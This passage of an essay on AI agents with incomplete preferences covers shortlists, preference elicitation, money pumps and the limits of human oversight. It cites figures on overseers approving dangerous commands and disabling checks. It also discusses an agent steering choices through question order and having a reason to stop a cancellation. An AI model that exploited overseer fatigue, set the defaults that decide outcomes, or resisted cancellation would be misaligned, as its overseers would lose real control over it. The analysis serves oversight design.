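Tarsney gives several reasons for preferring heavier tails. With thinner tails, an agent would have to be enormously more confident in one astronomical total than in the next number, which seems to require knowledge that nobody has. There is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, or therefore on the number of beings in it. An agent that gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also ends up with heavy tails when it averages its distributions.

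These reasons concern the value of the whole world, so they apply less well to a rescue service that cares only about its own results. The service may be very uncertain about the results of a thousand other launches, but each launch saves at least zero people and at most everyone in danger. The total is therefore bounded, and the tails of its distribution are too thin for Tarsney's result to apply. The service could keep A permissible by counting only its own rescues, or exclude A by counting the value of the whole world. The principal should make that choice, because it determines what the service is responsible for.

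If the principal is unsure which distribution to use, the agent could exclude a plan only if every plausible distribution excludes it, as with Wang's value functions. A commenter on *Layman's summary of resolving pascallian decision problems*, a forum post explaining Tarsney's paper, suggests nearly the opposite, that you should prefer a plan that dominates under even one distribution you take seriously. The first policy keeps A on the list if anybody takes a background scale of 20 seriously, and the second removes it if anybody takes 40 seriously. Since the first policy lengthens the list and the second shortens it, the agent could tell the officer that B rules out A if the background scale is above 35 and not otherwise.

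### Whether long lists put people off

If the set stays large, the agent could show all of it. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, shoppers passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. According to *Customers given too many choices are 10x less likely to buy*, a summary of the study, 40% of customers stopped to taste when there were 6 jams and 30% of those bought a jar, while 60% stopped when there were 24 but only 3% of those bought one. About 12 of every hundred customers therefore bought from the small display and about 2 from the large one. People who stopped tasted about 1.5 jams on average at either table. Jarrett (2009), in *Is less always more?*, notes that traditional economics held that consumers could only gain from more choice.

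Later experiments did not consistently show the same pattern. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was virtually zero, but results varied considerably, with strong overload in some studies and benefits from more options in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify any condition sufficient to produce overload.

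Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, reached a different result by taking the circumstances into account. More options are more likely to cause trouble when the decision is difficult, the options are complex to compare, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to minimise effort. Once the analysis includes these factors, assortment size has a significant effect. They also found that four common signs of overload (lower satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to something else) were equally good measures of it.

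The near-zero average is therefore not very reassuring for an agent with a permissive rule. The rule removes the plans that are easy to reject and leaves plans that are each better than the others at something, so they are hard to compare. If the agent has done its job, the officer is also unsure what she prefers, because otherwise the agent could have asked about her preferences and settled the choice itself. An officer at the end of a long shift may also want to finish quickly. Her situation then meets most of the conditions in Chernev and colleagues' list.

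The research offers less evidence about how good her choice will be. A shopper who walks away from the jam table loses little, but an officer who puts off choosing may lose lives. She may also be satisfied with a poor plan. A plainer difficulty is that reading 157 plans at two minutes each would take her more than five hours. If she has ten minutes, she will read five, probably the first five, so whoever orders the list decides which plans she considers.

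### Why a shortlist needs another rule

Showing everything can thus leave her with a choice in name only. Showing her a few plans avoids that, but the agent needs a rule beyond the permissive one to pick them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing among undominated actions "the fundamentally hard part of decision making under uncertainty" and describes the three most prominent criteria. One maximises the average result, weighted by somebody's probabilities. Another, maximin, picks the action whose worst result is best. The third minimises the largest regret, meaning the gap between an action's result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

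An agent could use any of these criteria to rank plans for a shortlist, and the rankings can disagree completely. Suppose calm and stormy weather are equally likely, plan B works only in calm weather, and the agent has found a plan E that uses a boat.

| Plan | Saved if calm | Saved in a storm | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
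| E | 18 | 5 | 11.5 | 5 | 6 |

B has the best average, A has the best worst result, and E has the smallest maximum regret. A shortlist of two would contain B and E by average, A and E by worst result, and E and B by maximum regret. An officer who values certainty above everything would want A, which appears only on the second shortlist. Leaving out E would also do harm, because the principal with the square-root utility, who preferred A to B, would prefer E to either, with a utility of about 3.24 against 3.16 for A.

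With longer lists, the extra rule does most of the narrowing. Cutting 157 plans to one takes a little over seven halvings. If the agent first cuts the list to three, it makes nearly six of those halvings and leaves the officer about one and a half. A lottery would avoid ranking the plans, but it lowers quality, as the forty-option example showed, and the officer still never learns about the plans it leaves out.

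The dilemma is real, but how serious it is depends on how much the permissible plans differ. If 150 of the 157 are the same rescue with slightly different departure times, an agent can show one of those 150 and lose almost nothing. Designers could respond to the dilemma by having the agent choose a varied shortlist, ask the officer questions that shorten the list, or let her browse the whole set.

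### Showing plans that differ

An agent can build a varied shortlist by starting with one permissible plan and repeatedly adding the plan that differs most from those already listed. It doesn't have to know the officer's priorities, because it aims to include a good plan for whatever they might be. Ranking plans by average result relies on a single set of priorities, which may not be hers.

With few criteria, showing a small, varied set of plans works well. Suppose plans score on speed and safety, and the best available plans are those where the squares of the two scores add up to 100. The fastest of these scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety. An agent could show three plans scoring 9.7 and 2.6, 7.1 and 7.1, and 2.6 and 9.7. However the officer weighs speed against safety, one of these gives her at least 96% of the value of her best plan. If the agent instead showed three plans close to the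 middle, someone who cared only about speed would get about 77%.

With more criteria, three plans can't cover the possibilities. Suppose there are five criteria and the squares of each plan's five scores add up to 100. One of the three plans has to be the best on the list for at least two criteria, and it can't score above 7.1 on both. Somebody who cares only about the one on which it scores lower will get at most 71% of the 10 she could have had. Longer lists reduce the loss but bring back the reading problem. Limiting the weights to those somebody could defend, as Wang proposes, would also reduce the loss, since few defensible priorities ignore four criteria out of five.

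The agent also has to measure how much the plans differ. Two plans may have identical scores but rescue people from different villages, and an agent that compared only the scores would treat them as duplicates, missing the difference that matters most to the villagers. A varied list can also include extreme plans that nobody would choose, like the cheap inland town in the holiday example. If the officer tends to pick the middle option, these extremes determine which plan is in the middle.

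### Cutting the set by asking

The agent could ask the officer questions instead of choosing plans for her. If each answer removed half of the plans, five questions would cut 157 plans to about five, and eight would leave one. In practice the answers won't split the set so evenly, but even a few answers could save her hours of reading.

The order of an agent's questions can change which plan a user ends up with. Suppose four plans score as follows on speed and safety: 9 and 1, 7 and 5, 5 and 7, and 1 and 9. If the agent asks her to keep the two fastest plans and then the safer of those, she gets the plan with 7 and 5. If it asks her to keep the two safest and then the faster of those, she gets the plan with 5 and 7, even though her priorities are the same. An agent that could choose which question to ask first could therefore pick her plan while appearing only to consult her.

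Questions that compare whole plans avoid this. If she prefers 7 and 5 to 5 and 7, she gives speed more than half the weight, and the agent can remove the two slower plans because neither is best at any such weight. If she then prefers 7 and 5 to 9 and 1, her weight on speed is below two-thirds and one plan remains. Each answer narrows the range of weights that fit her preferences, and the order of the answers doesn't change the final range. If she can't say which of two plans she prefers, the agent should keep both. Her own uncertainty then determines which plans are left, which is much closer to what the reserved choice was meant to be.

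This method can eliminate the plan a person wants, though. Suppose a fifth plan scores 5.5 on both criteria. No other plan beats it on both, so it belongs in the permissible set. But for any weights, either the plan with 7 and 5 or the one with 5 and 7 is worth at least 6, so the agent would eliminate the fifth plan whatever answers it got. An officer who insisted on at least 5.5 for both speed and safety would want exactly that plan, but a weighted sum can't represent her requirement.

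The agent still chooses which plans to compare, and people may form their preferences as they answer, so an early question could influence later answers. A fixed rule for choosing questions, such as always asking the one that should split the remaining plans most evenly, would give the agent less room to influence the answers, and people could check afterwards whether the agent had followed it.

### Sliders in radiotherapy

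Hospitals already choose from permissible sets too large to list. In radiotherapy, a planner has to give a tumour a high dose while sparing the healthy organs around it. Each organ adds a criterion, and the machine's settings vary continuously, so the plans that no other plan beats form a continuous surface. Traditionally, the planner guesses how much weight to put on each organ, has the software calculate the best plan for those weights, checks the result and tries again.

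Some planning systems let the user move along that surface instead. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. The hospital sets firm requirements, such as a minimum dose for the tumour.
2. The software calculates a collection of good plans in advance, some favouring one organ and some another.
3. The user sees one plan with a slider for each criterion. As she moves a slider to spare one organ, the software mixes the stored plans and displays the effect on the others.
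4. She can lock a slider once an organ's dose is low enough, and the others then move only as far as the lock allows.
5. When she is satisfied, she chooses that plan, and the software converts it into instructions for the machine.

Mixing works because radiation doses add up. Suppose one stored plan gives the rectum an average dose of 30 units and the bladder 50, and another reverses those doses. Delivering half of each gives both organs 40. A plan calculated for balance might have given each organ 37, so mixing gives a slightly worse plan, though storing more plans narrows the gap. The collection is a kind of shortlist, but the user can also choose mixtures of the plans in it.

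Where it is available, this is the best of the three answers to the dilemma. The doctor doesn't have to read hundreds of plans or state her weights in the abstract. She can try sparing the bladder more, see how much worse that is for the rectum, and stop when the harm seems too great. No rule has to rank the plans before she sees them, and if her priorities were different she would end up somewhere else on the surface.

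Choosing with sliders also depends on conditions that many choices don't meet. Someone has to decide which criteria get a slider, and the user can't steer towards anything the software doesn't measure. Each extra criterion requires more stored plans and gives the user another control to think about. The software has to start from some plan, and a user in a hurry may not move far from it. Patients live with the side effects but don't move the sliders, so a patient who would accept damage to one organ to protect another has to say so before the planning is finished.

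Most importantly, doses can be mixed, but many other options, such as travel destinations and rescue plans, can't. The agent can only move from one of these options to another. For example, the officer might look at plan B and ask for a similar plan that was less likely to save no one, and the agent could show her the boat plan, E. The agent would still need a rule for which plans count as similar, but it would apply the rule after she had said what she wanted to change, so her reason would help determine what she saw next.

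## When choices come in sequence or faster than people can make them

A doctor moving sliders chooses one plan and has some time to do so, while a rescue service has to decide repeatedly, often with a different officer on duty. An agent can offer the service only permissible plans at every step and still lead it to a plan it would have ruled out at the start.

### From A to B to C

Suppose the evening officer has plan A ready, which will save 10 people for certain. The agent then finds plan B, which has an even chance of saving 24, and tells her that she may switch. Neither plan dominates the other, so she may choose either, and she takes B. Switching releases one of the boats that A needed. The launch has to wait for the tide, and at midnight another officer comes on duty. The agent lets her choose between B and plan C, which uses the remaining boat to save 9 people for certain. Neither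 of these dominates the other, and the new officer takes C.

The service now has nine certain rescues when it could have had ten. A dominates C, so the agent would have struck out C if both had appeared on the same list. But each officer picked a permissible plan from those in front of her, so an investigator would find no mistake in either decision. If similar offers kept coming, the service could lose one more certain rescue with each pair of switches, and after 18 permissible switches its plan would save only one person.

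Whoever controls the order of the offers therefore has some power over the result. An agent could move the service from A to C by offering the plans two at a time, but not by showing all three together.

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of choices that leaves someone worse off by her own standards. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes pumps in which the agent's preferences require each step from pumps in which they only permit it. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, an agent whose preferences never run in a circle is safe from the first kind, even if it doesn't look ahead. The officers' choices were a pump of the second kind, because each officer could have kept the plan she inherited.

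### A rule that remembers earlier options

Petersen's remedy for this is a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now and that no other currently acceptable plan dominated earlier. Petersen also gives a wider version for agents that discover new options as they go. Under it, an agent never picks an option if it knew it could have had a better one before. At midnight, an agent following this version would find A in its record of earlier options and rule out C.

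The guarantee is that the agent never ends up with a plan it knew to be worse than another it could have had. Petersen shows that an agent can achieve this by making a fresh plan at every step, by working backwards from the choices it expects to make later, or by sticking to its original plan. But these results concern one agent that makes all the choices itself. An officer who takes over a shift at midnight may not know what the previous officer turned down, so the agent has to keep a record.

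That record should cover whole plans, including what to do if circumstances change. Suppose a forecast due at midnight is equally likely to put B's chance of success at 80% or at 20%. After a bad forecast, the night officer may well prefer C, which saves 9 for certain, to a 20% chance of saving 24. An agent that barred any option worse than one given up earlier would refuse her. But the evening officer could have planned to prepare B and fall back on C after a bad forecast. That plan has a 40% chance of saving 24 people and a 90% chance of saving at least 9, so A doesn't dominate it. An agent that compared whole plans would therefore let the night officer switch to C. Petersen also defines plans as including a choice for each contingency, but leaves cases that combine chance events with unforeseen options for later work.

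The rule's drawback is that early choices bind later ones. Without the forecast, the night officer gets a list with only B on it. Even if she values certainty above everything, she must launch the gamble her colleague preferred, though her colleague's attitude to risk was no better founded than hers. The agent should at least show her C and explain that A, which the evening officer gave up, was better.

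The rule also makes the agent treat a change of mind like a mistake. The traveller might give up Lisbon with the cheaper flight for Barcelona, then decide after a week's thought that she really wants Lisbon, when only the ordinary fare is left. Lisbon at that fare is worse than an option she gave up, so the agent would hold her to Barcelona. Some of Petersen's derivations assume that the agent's preferences stay stable over time. But one reason for leaving hard choices to people is that they may form new preferences by thinking the choices through.

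A warning would be enough for the traveller. The agent could point out that she gave up a cheaper fare and let her book anyway, since she bears the cost. A firm bar makes more sense for the rescue service, where the loss comes from two officers making conflicting choices and falls on other people.

### Whether the gaps in the agent's preferences last

Petersen was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Of the three toppings, John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. So they can't get from mushroom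 to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would prefer pepperoni.

John and David can both gain by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, a lottery decides whether John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and whether David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. With the right odds, they expect to have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with such gaps tend to fill them by contract or by committing in advance, and then act like a maximiser with a single scale.

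Plans A, B and C show the same thing in reverse. Suppose the service starts with C and can reach A only by switching to B first. If it switches only to plans that dominate its current one, it will refuse B and never reach A.

Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive, not rigorous, and list its weak points. It requires the friends to agree about which offers are likely to come, and to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument considers only a "myopic veto rule", which turns down any option that ranks lower on even one of the agent's scales. Petersen similarly replies that an agent that looks ahead can accept B on the way to A, so it avoids dominated results without completing its preferences.

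Wentworth then raised the worry, described earlier in connection with the off switch, that the agent picks one plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the way repeated choices can shrink the set of permissible options. Wentworth objects that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the first moment. He cares whether the agent would use resources to get one result and not the other, whatever its preferences allowed beforehand.

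Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. An agent that picked B from a set of options might pick A+ from the same set next time, which it wouldn't do if it preferred B.

Petersen also proves limits on trammelling for cases without chance events. If the agent's later choices bring no new options, it can still pick any option that was permissible at the start. If new options do appear, it can still choose among options that are incomparable with one another and that no other option beats. A and B meet this condition until the agent learns of a plan that dominates one of them. But Petersen concedes that an agent surprised by a new option may have to choose a particular one of two incomparable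 options. The night officer is in this position when the rule leaves her with B because nobody foresaw C.

The dispute is less worrying when a person makes the choice. Once the evening officer has chosen B, the agent ought to act as if it preferred B, because its job is to carry out B well. The danger comes if the night officer wants to cancel the launch and the agent has a reason to stop her. To avoid this, the agent would have to be neutral about whether an officer cancels a plan as well as about which plan an officer picks, and the permissive rule doesn't guarantee this.

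### Ten people's full attention

An agent that consults people at every step also needs a lot of their time. Suppose a hundred agents each raise 12 choices an hour and a person needs 30 seconds for each. That makes 1,200 choices, or ten hours of work, every hour. Ten people could keep up only if they never took a break and the requests arrived evenly.

Requests usually arrive unevenly, so some have to wait. The table shows the average wait with one overseer if requests come at random and agents do other work while they wait.

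| Agents per overseer | Share of her time taken up | Average wait before she starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | keeps growing |

A hard choice is also likely to take longer than thirty seconds. If each choice took two minutes, the hundred agents would need forty people. In the off-switch inequality, a longer wait counts against asking, so an agent that takes the wait into account has less reason to ask as the queue grows.

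Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless vehicles have to make split-second decisions without consulting anyone, which reduces human control somewhat. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. Wang does not propose that people take back control of every hard choice, because driving may involve many of them, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of self-driving and create serious hazards.

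Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military uses, and suggests focusing on agents that don't have to choose very often or very fast. Healthcare seems too broad a category for this. The software for sepsis patients recommended doses for four-hour intervals, which gives a doctor time to choose between two treatments, though not necessarily for every patient on a busy ward.

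### What happens when people approve all day

The best evidence on attention comes from software development, where coding agents ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval.

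Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases it allowed a command that the tester refused.

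These are a company's figures about its own product, and the company benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. The 89% should also be compared with how often the check blocks harmless commands, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people paying less attention as requests pile up. Like the clinicians who missed conditions when a model made no prediction, the testers relied on the system to alert them to problems.

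According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An agent that asks for permission too often may therefore end up with no one overseeing it.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging, because a plan is closer to what an agent with a permissive rule would show. People may look harder when deciding what to do than when deciding only whether one command is safe. But some of those rejections may be requests for changes, and a person can reject a plan without comparing it with others.

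Inattention would also be harder to notice in a hard choice, because every option is permissible. An officer who always takes the top plan never makes a visible mistake, as a tester does by approving a dangerous command. A service could check for inattention by shuffling the plans and seeing whether her picks depend on their positions.

Companies that produce software with AI have begun to run short of reviewers. Developers normally review each other's proposed changes to a program, called pull requests, before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The figure had nearly doubled by the tenth month, when the company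 attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

He and colleagues studied one company with unlimited AI tools, which they regard as an unusually favourable case for gains in output. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did later fixes, so these figures show no sign that the code got worse. But the company measured success by counting merged changes, which reflected the extra output without showing that much of the reviewing had moved from people to software.

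Other research shows that reviewers can engage closely with the AI-written code they get to. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Reviewers therefore seem to discuss some changes more than before and many not at all, without anyone necessarily having decided which.

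*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers because mandatory human review of AI-written code creates an appearance of assurance and makes reviewers the next bottleneck. The argument is quite strong where the aim is to find faults, since an automated check may well find more than a tired person. But a check for faults can't choose between two sound changes when one makes a program faster and the other makes it easier to use. The concern about a mere appearance of human review still applies to that choice, because a person who settles 120 such questions an hour may have very little influence on the results.

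### Four ways to ask less

Suppose only one officer is available for the 1,200 choices. The table shows how she could spend an hour under four arrangements, assuming that 5% of the choices have stakes above a threshold and that the agents can sort all 1,200 into 20 groups.

| Arrangement | What reaches her in an hour | Time for each | What she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chosen once | Nothing, unless the policy is under review | Weeks, in advance | How to settle a whole class of cases |
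| Default with a veto | 1,200 picks that the agents have made | 3 seconds | Whether to stop a pick |
| Asking above a threshold | 60 choices | 1 minute | The largest choices |
| Batching | 20 groups of choices | 3 minutes | One answer for each group |

For example, people could choose once among the liver-transplant policies that Bertsimas's team simulated. One of them, as Wang describes it, ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Suppose a patient with an urgency score of 34 is 300 miles away, and a patient who scores 30 is at the donor's hospital. With a penalty of one point per 100 miles, the distant patient scores 31 and gets the liver, but at two points per 100 miles she scores 28 and the local patient gets it.

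The policymakers decide how large the penalty should be, and so how many extra deaths they would accept to make access fairer between regions. They can take months over this and see the effects on the whole population, which a surgeon with one liver to allocate cannot. A fixed policy also prevents drift from A to C, because an agent with a complete ranking never ends up with a worse option through a series of harmless steps. Here people complete the agent's preferences, openly and aware of the consequences, whereas Wentworth feared that the agent would complete them itself.

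But doctors and patients then have no say in the individual case, and the policy may fit badly when a patient differs from anyone the policymakers imagined. A choice can also look different as a policy, as launching B did when Thoma's reasoning was applied to a thousand rescues. The policymakers should therefore review the penalty from time to time, though the policies themselves could drift from A to B to C if each new committee reverses the last one.

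Self-driving cars already work this way, except that engineers choose the weights. A regulator could have the engineers simulate many sets of weights, publish how each would affect passengers, cyclists and journey times, discard the dominated sets, and let an accountable body choose among the rest. People would then decide how to distribute the risk, but not what the car does at a particular junction.

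If the agent instead acts on a default that the overseer can veto, she decides only whether to intervene, and the default stands for everything she doesn't look at. Suppose she properly considers one pick in ten and would have picked differently half the time. She changes 5% of the outcomes, and another 45% differ from what she would have picked. So whoever sets the default makes the main decision. Keeping the current plan unless someone objects would stop the service drifting from A to C, but it would miss gains that require passing through an incomparable plan, as John and David did.

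People do use such vetoes when they are watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt more often, at about 9% of steps versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. A veto also needs time to work, so it is better suited to bookings that a traveller can cancel than to a helicopter launch.

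A machine can also hold the veto. In Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check blocks risky commands, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for manual approval. A rescue service could use a similar check to stop plans that the rule should have excluded, so the officer can concentrate on choosing between sound ones.

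If choices are sorted by a threshold of stakes, the overseer makes the large ones herself and leaves the small ones to a coin toss or a default. She then has a full minute for each of the 60 choices in the table, or two minutes each if a stricter threshold leaves her only 30. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent write all his code without asking but reviews its work himself when it affects other teams. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

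People don't always supervise harder work more closely. The Decoder reports that among developers who build on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covers 87% of the agent's actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Complex tasks aren't necessarily high-stakes, but a security flaw probably matters more than most single lines of code.

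If the agent estimates the stakes itself and guesses too low, it may make a choice the overseer should have seen. Small choices can also add up. A booking agent that may spend up to $50 per purchase without asking could buy forty extras at $45 each and spend $1,800, so the threshold should apply to the running total as well as to each purchase. Even when requests are rare, people may not read them carefully. In Anthropic's test, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before many requests had tired them. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so asking about plans may help more than asking less often.

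With batching, the overseer gives one answer to a group of similar choices. For example, twelve agents supplying flood shelters might all need to choose between sending blankets tonight and sending a larger load tomorrow. She decides what matters more for shelters of that kind, in effect setting a short-lived policy. If the agents show her how the shelters differ, she can decide separately for an unusual one, such as a shelter that houses small children. If they group the cases by score alone, she may never learn about the children.

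A large batch, like a policy, changes how a gamble looks, so an officer who would launch A for a single rescue might launch B for a hundred. Whoever sets the batch size can therefore influence her answer. Larger batches also take longer to examine. At the company He and colleagues studied, the extra pull requests were also larger, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

Batching helps when choices come in sequence. An officer who sees A, B and C on the same page won't switch from A to B and then to C, because the agent can remove C before she starts. But the earliest choice in a batch has to wait until the others arrive, and the rescue may not leave time for that.
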